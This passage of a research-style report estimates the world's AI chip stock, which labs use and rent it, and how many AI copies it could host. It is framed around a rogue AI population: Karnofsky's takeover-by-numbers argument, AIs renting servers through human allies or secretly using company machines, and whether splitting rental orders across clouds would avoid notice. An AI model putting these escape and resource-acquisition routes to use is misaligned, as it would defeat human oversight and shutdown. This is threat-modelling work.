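Nvidia reports a segment called "sovereign AI", which made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. If those customers paid average prices, they bought about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that companies own most sovereign AI projects, with governments supporting or promoting them. Nvidia has said these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many of them are local cloud companies, so the sovereign chips and the smaller clouds' chips are mostly the same chips.

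*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that governments' and universities' share of AI supercomputer performance shrank as companies built larger machines. Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's GPU clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Governments in the Gulf and India have attracted very large projects, but the available figures are for planned power capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announcements of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, the planned Emirati sites alone would hold about 3.8 million H100e, nearly a fifth of the reference stock. Developers may never finish some of these sites, and the world's stock will be several times larger by the time they finish the rest.

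### What the leading labs use

Epoch AI separately estimates how much computing power the largest AI labs use, regardless of who owns the chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these medians for the end of 2025. The last column shows each median as a share of 16 million H100e, the stock in operation assuming chips start running one quarter after delivery.

| Lab | Million H100e in use | 90% range | Share of operating stock |
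|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.1** | | **38%** |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer one. This mix provides around 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts could power about 1.8 million H100e. The full simulation gives slightly less because it includes some older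 chips and accounts for the possibility that the 1.9 gigawatts also covers cooling. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar estimate of 1.64 million H100e.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI, as a competitor, has a reason to make Anthropic look small, but reported spending suggests an even lower number. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo gave it about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Its spending may have been low because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because its Trainium and TPU chips cost less to rent. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), was only a rough figure of 1 million H100e or more.

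The main difficulty in estimating Google DeepMind's share is separating the lab from the rest of Google. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, or 69%, were running at the end of 2025. Google has disclosed that about half its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, which includes outside customers and businesses that use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, which is 1.6 million H100e. Meta's lab raises the same problem, because Meta also runs large AI models to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assigns the lab about half of Meta's operating chips, with a range of a third to four fifths.

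SpaceXAI's figure is fairly certain because the company owns most of the chips it uses and keeps them at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. These sites had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and most of the rest were rented. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median total of 635,000 H100e, slightly above the 615,000 in the announcement.

If chips take two quarters to start work, the operating stock falls to 12 million H100e, but Google's and Meta's running fleets shrink too. Epoch AI's lower estimates for those fleets put the five labs' use at about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the operating stock. The labs therefore used less than half of the world's operating AI chips under either assumption, as Epoch AI concluded in May 2026.

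The labs' figures leave out some machines that run their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI probably doesn't count. Epoch AI thinks including them could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, or more than 400,000 H100e. OpenAI may lack control over these chips, so its records of computer activity might not cover every copy of its models.

Much of the rest of the world's AI computing power probably goes to advertising and content recommendation, smaller AI developers, models whose weights anyone can download, and work on images, video, biology or robots. Epoch AI has not tried to measure each of these uses.

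### How 2026 has changed the picture

Labs now rent chips from each other. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs (probably also about 280,000 H100e) from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's own lab could use around 1.1 million of them.

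Anthropic is also buying its own chips. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI interprets a remark by Broadcom's chief executive as a plan to deliver 1 gigawatt of them in 2026. That would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e at 2.3 H100e each. Anthropic would then own more computing power than it used in total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025.

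### Could two labs hold most of the world's chips by 2028?

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry, they will eventually use most of its chips. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with an example in which two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

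The date at which they pass half depends heavily on the growth rates. Using the September estimates, the two labs had 2.9 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or 18%. Their share would then develop as follows:

| End of year | Labs grow 4×, world 3× | Labs grow 4×, world 2.5× | Labs grow 3×, world 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 24% | 29% | 22% |
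| 2027 | 33% | 47% | 26% |
| 2028 | 43% | 75% | 32% |

At the growth rates in Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs' share of the world's stock passes half in mid-2029. It passes half in early 2028 if the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the recent pace of chip sales. If the labs' growth slows to threefold a year, their share is still below a third at the end of 2028.

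OpenAI's plans suggest that the slower path is a real possibility. The company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and the chips are as efficient as a GB200, OpenAI would have about 14.5 million H100e. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the total sold would reach about 120 million H100e by then. OpenAI's share of all chips sold would rise only from 9% to 12%, or somewhat more with newer chips that do more work per watt.

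Other evidence suggests faster growth. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it can afford to outbid other users.

This growth can't continue for many years, because a lab that already uses most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that if the labs reached that limit, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. Spending on AI data centres and equipment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

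If two labs used a large part of the world's AI hardware, their security teams would be responsible for what ran on it. Ownership could still be spread more widely, since both labs rent most of their chips from several cloud companies.

### Where the chips stand

Most AI chips are in the United States. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. These figures come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports database, which combines customs records with data on domestic production (Epoch AI, *AI chips*), so the Chinese share includes chips made in China.

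Applying these shares to the reference stock gives about 14.4 million H100e in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million in all other countries. These figures are approximate because sales and customs records don't cover exactly the same chips.

Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) own about 78% of the stock. If 72% of the stock is in the United States, at least 6%, or 1.2 million H100e, belongs to these companies but is located abroad. The true amount is probably larger, because other owners also have chips in the United States. An American regulator could pressure the companies that own the chips abroad, but physical access to those chips would depend on another government.

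China's share of the chip stock is 10% by location but 5% by official ownership. Smuggled chips may account for part of this gap, but customs records are also unreliable about them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even if the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI chips at $15,000 per H100e, it would be about 210,000 H100e, or 1% of the reference stock.

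Other measures give China a larger share. Europe 2031 calculates from Epoch AI's ownership data that China has around 11% when measured by electric power. This share is probably higher because Chinese companies' chips use more electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China at 15% and the United States at about 75%, but it counted only known supercomputers. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's supercomputer data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

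China's largest data centres are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, so Horinger would have around 80,000.

### Which chips outsiders can rent

The following table divides the reference stock by owner at the end of 2025. China's figure counts only official purchases, so "Others" includes the smuggled chips.

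| Owner | Million H100e | Share | Available to outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | About half serves the cloud business, including businesses that use Gemini |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 34% | A large part, much of it under contract to AI labs |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% | None; Meta had no cloud business |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | Nearly all, but a few large customers take most of it |
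| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | None until 2026, when SpaceX began renting chips out |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 5% | Unknown; Epoch AI doesn't separate cloud companies from others |
| Others | 3.3 | 17% | The smaller clouds' part, perhaps more than half |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** | |

A rough upper limit for the rentable part of the stock is about 12 million H100e, or 60% of the total. This counts all the chips owned by Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, half of Google's and half of the "Others". OpenAI and Anthropic already used 2.9 million of these, which leaves around 9 million.

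A new customer could have rented far fewer than the 9 million H100e. Some were still waiting to be installed, and Microsoft and Amazon used part of their capacity for their own products and research. Other customers had reserved chips for years ahead. At CoreWeave, one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of revenue in 2025.

Price is another obstacle. In August 2025, an H100e cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour on a long contract, so renting 1% of the reference stock (200,000 H100e) would have cost $190 million to $230 million a month. Chips have since become scarcer. Google's agreement with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, which would raise the monthly cost to over $650 million.

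An order to rent 1% of the stock would attract attention. It equals about a quarter of everything CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025, so a rogue population would have to become one of a hyperscaler's largest customers or divide its orders among many clouds.

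## Karnofsky's argument that training hardware can run hundreds of millions of copies

One percent of the reference stock, or 200,000 H100e, could run either four million or 40,000 copies of an AI, depending on which estimate of the hardware needed per copy is right. The larger number follows from a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it, because whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

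Karnofsky uses "human-level" to mean able to do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. Several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the number of people Intel or Google employs, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He considers this only a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so the population could soon reach billions.

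### The two inputs

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that a running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training budget could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or 317 million years. That is the same as running 317 million copies for one year.

Both numbers are based on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020). She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, using biological quantities such as the brain's computing power as reference points.

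Karnofsky describes 10¹⁴ operations a second as about a tenth of the report's central estimate. The comparison fits Cotra's estimate for the human brain, about 10¹⁵, but for the AI itself she used 10¹⁶, to allow for the state of AI design in 2020. Each of his copies therefore needs a hundredth of the computing power she expected.

His training figure is also low, because he assumed that human-level AI would arrive fairly soon, around 2036. Of Cotra's three main scenarios, the one that needs the least computation has a median of about 10³¹ operations. Dividing that by her median for running one copy, 10¹⁶ operations per second, gives 10¹⁵ seconds of running time. That is enough to run 32 million copies for a year, a tenth of Karnofsky's number.

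Karnofsky wrote that the central assumptions of Cotra's report would give more copies than his own. This is true for the scenarios that need more training computation. The middle one needs 3 × 10³⁴ operations, enough to run 95 billion copies for a year, but the whole reference stock would take more than 20,000 years to perform them.

### Why training is so much more expensive than running

The ratio between the two costs depends on how much experience an AI needs in order to learn. Cotra's formula for the three scenarios is:

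**training operations = F × H × KPᵅ**

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H is the "horizon", roughly how many seconds the model must act before the training process can judge its performance. KPᵅ is the number of episodes of that length it needs, which grows with its number of weights, P. Dividing the training computation by F leaves H × KPᵅ, the total time the model spends learning. Karnofsky's inputs therefore imply that the AI needs 317 million years of experience to learn what people learn in a few decades, and that the same amount of computation could then run it for another 317 million years.

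An AI that needed less computation to train would leave its developer with hardware for fewer copies. Cotra also considered a case in which training takes about as much computation as a brain performs in a human lifetime, with a median of about 10²⁸ operations. That much computation would run only 32,000 copies for a year if each used 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Training a language model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the model's weights. The computing power used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 30 trillion tokens.

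### The share of the reference stock

10³⁰ operations spread over a year is 3.2 × 10²² a second. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations a second, so Karnofsky's population of 317 million copies needs about 16 million H100s running at full speed, or 0.05 H100e per copy. The hosting share is (317 million × 0.05) ÷ 20 million, or 79%.

Leading developers usually train for about 100 days, not a year, according to *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 analysis of how many human-level AIs might exist at first. Completing 10³⁰ operations in 100 days would take 58 million H100e, nearly three times the reference stock. A shorter training run needs more chips, so more copies can run at once afterward. In this case, the chips could run 1.2 billion copies for as long as the hardware lasted.

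The share would be far smaller in the mid-2030s, because the stock will have grown. *Counting AGIs* projects that a run of 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations will be possible in 2034, with electricity as the main limit from 2030. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives five scenarios for the world's AI computing power. In the middle scenario, computing power reaches 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations a second in 2035, and Karnofsky's population would need 0.4% of it. If chip designs and production stopped improving in 2025, the population would need about 31%.

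The amount of hardware also affects Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people could switch the servers off. He suggests that AIs could get human allies to rent servers for them, or secretly use a company's own machines while appearing to work for it. He thinks a relatively small space could house a huge population. On 2025 chips, all 317 million copies would fill about 23 campuses the size of New Carlisle. Three million copies would need about 150,000 H100e, less than a quarter of one such campus. His claim is therefore plausible for a few million copies but not for hundreds of millions.

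### The same calculation for current models

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. Current models also need much less arithmetic to run than his copies do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations.

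The compute a model needs per second also depends on how fast it runs. *Counting AGIs* describes a similar estimate for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used ten tokens a second as the human equivalent. The table uses that speed for both models.

| | Karnofsky's AI | GPT-4 (Davidson's inputs) | Largest run by mid-2026, with GPT-5's cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
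| Operations per second per copy | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 1–6 × 10¹² |
| Copies for a year | 317 million | 95,000 | 2.6–16 million |
| H100e per copy | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005–0.003 |
| H100e in total | 16 million | 480 | 8,000 |
| Hosting share | 79% | 0.002% | 0.04% |

The last column probably overstates the number of copies. It combines the compute used in the largest known training run with the compute GPT-5 uses per token, because developers rarely publish both numbers for one model. A training run of that size would normally produce a model that uses more compute per token than GPT-5.

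Davidson's own result for GPT-4 was 300,000 copies, because he assumed a training run of 115 days. He expected each new generation to have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. Training would then take a hundred times as much computing, and running the model would take ten times as much per token, so the number of copies would grow tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses fewer operations per token than the 10¹² Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

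Two other estimates in *Counting AGIs* are similar or higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, assumed that running costs would stay flat as models improved, and suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

### Memory limits and idle chips

All these calculations count only arithmetic, so they greatly overestimate how many copies of a current model a chip can run. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, according to the AI bench's *Kimi K2.6* (2026), so a token takes about 64 billion operations. At ten tokens a second, one H100 could in theory do the arithmetic for about 3,100 copies. But in a group of eight H100s, memory limits each chip to about 60 copies with short contexts or 4 with long ones, which is 50 to 800 times fewer.

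The AA-AgentPerf results give a more realistic estimate, that each copy needs 0.04 H100e on GB300s or 0.7 on H200s. If the largest training run took 100 days at a third of the chips' peak speed, it needed about 87,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the reference stock. That hardware could run about 2.2 million copies if it were all GB300s, or 124,000 if it were all H200s. For today's models, the training hardware can therefore run less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's number.

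Memory is less of a problem for Karnofsky's own copies, because each uses a twentieth of an H100's computing power. Cotra assumed about one weight for every 30 operations a second, which gives Karnofsky's AI around 3 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights would fill about 20 H100s. A group of 100 H100s running 2,000 copies would have about 3 gigabytes left for each copy's context, enough for roughly 90,000 tokens if the cache were as compact as Kimi K2.6's.

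Chips also spend much of their time below peak speed. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses 5% to 30% of peak arithmetic. The number of copies that training hardware could run depends on how this compares with training, which also falls short of the peak. If training reaches a third of peak speed, the hardware could run 48 to 285 million of Karnofsky's copies. The share of the world's chip stock needed to host a given number of copies depends directly on how well inference uses the chips. At 5% to 30% of peak, 317 million copies would need 53 to 320 million H100e, or 2.6 to 16 times the reference stock.

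### Models that reason at length

A copy that writes at the speed of human thought may still work more slowly than a person if it needs many more tokens for the same task. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, according to Epoch AI's analysis of tests by the evaluation organisation METR. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. A copy running around the clock at ten tokens a second produces 864,000 tokens a day, so each day it would do between a tenth of a person's workday and slightly more than a full one.

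GPT-5 would have to produce about 28 to 280 tokens a second to work as fast as a person. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that takes between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is near the top of this range, so it looks reasonable for work that GPT-5 could do, before allowing for idle chips. An AI that could do every remote job might need more computation.

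The computing power each copy needs in future depends on whether models learn to work with fewer tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes tracking whether the average stays between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens for each human workday of work. At ten million, a copy writing ten tokens a second would need almost 12 days to do one day's work.

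### Estimates based on the brain

One can instead assume that a copy needs as much computing power as a human brain. According to Shiller, Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and settled on an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is 0.5 H100e, so the reference stock could run 40 million brain-sized copies at full speed. Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second would require 5 H100e per copy, reducing the total to 4 million.

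These figures are rough because brains don't perform the kind of arithmetic that chips do. Much of the brain also controls the body and processes the senses. Shiller suggests that the parts needed for a mind might require only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is at or below Karnofsky's number.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many digital workers could run on 480,000 H100e, the amount it thought OpenAI used for inference in 2025. A brain-based method gives about 100,000. A token-based method compares the tokens GPT-5 produces in a day with the number needed for a human workday, which Epoch estimated from the speed of human thought and from METR's tests. This method gives 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. At 7 million, each worker needs about 0.07 H100e, close to Karnofsky's 0.05.

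The token-based number is more relevant to current models because it starts from what they actually do. But it counts only work they can already do, and Karnofsky's argument depends on copies that can do everything a remote worker can.

### How many AI minds the world's chips could run

The estimates of hardware per copy lead to very different totals for the reference stock:

| Basis of the estimate | H100e per copy | Copies on the whole reference stock |
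|---|---|---|
| Small language model (Shiller) | 0.0007 | 29 billion |
| Human-level AI (Karnofsky) | 0.05 | 400 million |
| Digital worker (Epoch AI) | 0.07 | 290 million |
| Human brain (Carlsmith) | 0.5 | 40 million |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | 5 | 4 million |

The digital worker's figure allows for idle chips, while the others assume full speed.

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, estimates the world total directly. It calculates that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. By its count, Nvidia had sold 4 million H100e by the end of 2024, which could therefore do the work of 8 million people. At the same rate, the reference stock could do the work of 40 million people, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers.

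01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. One of its three methods divides the AI industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year by the cost of an AI worker that produces 57.6 million tokens a month. This method measures how much AI work customers pay for, which can be well below what the chips could do. By contrast, Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that the chips being built could support more agents than the United States has workers.

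Shiller's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates how many "digital minds" there will be, defining them by visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. It assumes that they will use between 0.001% and 10% of the world's AI computing power. In its middle scenario for 2030, a 0.01% share could run 62,000 brain-sized minds or 44 million the size of Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta. The assumed model size therefore changes the population about 700-fold.

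Some of the report's inputs are too high. It lists the H100 at 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, about twice the dense figure. It also lists 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for running a larger Meta model, Llama-3 405B, although its own method (two operations per weight, at 100 tokens a second) gives 8 × 10¹³.

The report's category closest to a rogue AI is "free agents", which pursue their own goals with little oversight. Shiller expects people to build relatively few of them, because they have no obvious use and could be dangerous. The projections don't include free agents that copy themselves, although such copying could produce very large numbers of them, according to the report.

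## Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce

*Is a compute crunch coming?*, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, accounts for memory traffic as well as arithmetic, unlike the estimates based on training runs. Epoch AI calculated the output of one language model on one family of chips, then corrected the result with benchmark measurements. It estimated that the newest Nvidia chips in the world could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains. If each copy produces 35 tokens a second, a million copies would need between 0.07% and 2.8% of the reference stock.

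### The model, the chips and the requests

The chips are the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that they are all in racks of 72, which makes about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. By its estimate they provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, or 8 million H100e of the reference stock. (At 2.5 H100e per chip the total would be 8.5 million, which would raise the shares below by about 6%.)

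Epoch AI assumes that all these chips run Kimi K2.6, because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.6 scored 152, close to GPT-5's score in August 2025. That made it the best open model in May, but GPT-5.5 was already 8 points ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. A rogue AI that escaped from a leading developer in late 2026 would therefore be much more capable than the model in this calculation, and probably larger.

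Each request has a prompt of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens. The shortest setting is close to ordinary use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, found an average of about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Epoch AI also requires at least 35 tokens a second for each user, which is about the speed at which Moonshot serves its Kimi model.

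### How a rack divides its time

For each stage of a request, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic each take. It assumes the stage lasts as long as the slower of the two, since a chip can do both at once.

Suppose a GB200 rack runs 500 copies, each reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000. For all 500 copies, reading takes about 500 milliseconds of arithmetic but only about 1 millisecond of memory traffic, while writing takes 250 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1,118 milliseconds of memory traffic. A rack that finished reading before it started writing would need 1,618 milliseconds. Its memory links would be idle for nearly all of the reading, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle for most of the writing.

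Serving software fills these gaps by reading the next prompts while it writes the current answers, a technique called chunked prefill. The rack then needs only the larger of the two totals, which are 750 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1,119 milliseconds of memory traffic. This raises its output by 45%. For *B* copies, the formula is:

**time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

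When a rack runs more than about 870 copies, the arithmetic takes longer, and output stays at about 670,000 tokens a second (1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds) even if more copies are added.

Epoch AI also includes speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the rack needs fewer passes over the weights. Good versions triple the writing speed for a given number of copies and multiply total output by 1.6 to 2. They don't help once arithmetic limits output, because the large model still does the arithmetic for every token it checks.

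Longer prompts reduce output disproportionately. The model compares each token with the others in its context, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. The rack must also fetch a copy's whole cache from memory at every step of writing. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which reduces the amount of data fetched but requires three to four times as much arithmetic for the comparisons during writing.

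With both techniques and short prompts, the idealised model gives just over 600,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack and 36 billion across all the racks.

### Correcting the model with benchmark runs

Real racks lose time to communication between chips and to imperfect software. To measure these losses, Epoch AI used InferenceX, an open benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs on many combinations of chips and serving software. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent and vendor-neutral. Epoch AI used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. K2.5 appears to have the same core design as K2.6. Epoch AI compared the predicted and measured times to the first token and between later tokens, then adjusted three numbers to get the best fit.

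The fit gives 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak memory speed and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time the chips spend exchanging data. Without speculative decoding, the fixed delay alone would limit each copy to 200 tokens a second.

On average, the uncorrected model predicted five times the output that the benchmark runs achieved. The error was smaller for runs with high output, so the correction lowers the estimate for a full rack by less, from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. But the largest runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so the full-rack figure is an extrapolation. The 65% is also well above the 5% to 30% of peak arithmetic that Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of digital workers. The May figures therefore describe well-tuned racks that are always full, and a rogue population probably couldn't do as well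 on rented or stolen hardware.

### From tokens to copies

Epoch AI gives its results in tokens per second. Dividing them by 35 gives the number of copies that could each write continuously at 35 tokens per second. With 25,000-token prompts, for example, 6 billion tokens per second is enough for 171 million copies. Those copies would run on 8 million H100e, so each needs 0.047 H100e, and a million need 47,000 H100e, or 0.23% of the reference stock.

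| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies on all the racks | Copies per chip | H100e per copy | Hosting share of a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 571 million | 168 | 0.014 | 0.07% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 171 million | 50 | 0.047 | 0.23% |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 4 | 0.56 | 2.8% |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40.

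A GB200 rack also has enough memory to hold the copies. It has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the weights take only half a terabyte. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, each rack runs about 300 copies, and their caches fill about 1.3 terabytes. At 8,000 tokens, it runs nearly 12,000 copies, and their caches fill 3.3 terabytes.

The middle row is close to the 57.5 coding agents per GB300 that Nvidia measured in the AA-AgentPerf test, with contexts of similar length. The agreement is partly luck, because the test has its own speed targets and replays whole coding sessions, in which the chips can reuse text they have already processed. It also uses a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Performance*.

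Prices suggest that real copies need more hardware than this. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, including the cost of reading 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 written. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second produces 3 million a day, which would cost $36 at that price. Renting 0.047 H100e for a day costs about $1.70 at the long-contract prices of August 2025, or $5 at the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, so profit doesn't explain the 7- to 20-fold gap. Older chips and idle hours probably explain much of it, and a rogue population might have both.

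### Copies that keep their context

The May model treats every request as new, so the chips process the whole prompt again for each 1,000 tokens of output. A rogue copy would more likely work on one task for hours. If its cache stayed in memory, the chips would need to process only the new text.

The effect is largest for long contexts. At 35 tokens a second, a rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each writing step, or 23.6 after the fixed delay. In that time, a GB200 rack running at 30% of its peak memory speed moves about 4.1 terabytes. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes, which leaves 3.6 for the caches of about 800 copies with 128,000 tokens each, compared with about 300 copies in the table. The share needed for a million copies would therefore fall from 2.8% to about 1%. Reading new text would raise that share, and speculative decoding would lower it.

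The caches take up a lot of memory, so serving systems often move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this on one server with eight B300 chips, which ran 512 coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours at a time. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60% of the reading in the ordinary setup repeated text from earlier in the same sessions. Storing the caches on shared drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA and Nebius sell such equipment or services, so they had a reason to choose a favourable test, but the saving is consistent with how agents work.

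### Larger models, faster copies and scattered chips

The table below shows how the share for a million copies changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | 8,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 0.23% | 2.8% |
| Model that needs four times as much hardware | 0.28% | 0.93% | 11% |
| 100 tokens a second per copy | 0.20% | 0.67% | 8% |
| 10 tokens a second per copy | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
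| Only enough copies to match the hours of a million employees | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| Similar chips in servers of eight | 0.13% | 0.44% | 5.3% |
| One copy for every eight H100s | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The factor of four for a larger model comes from prices. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. If half of GPT-5.5's price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, it costs 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

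The best models of late 2026 may need far more computing power per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so Li and Bye derived the number of chips from projected memory shipments. Those chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so 33 to 167 million agents could supply those hours.

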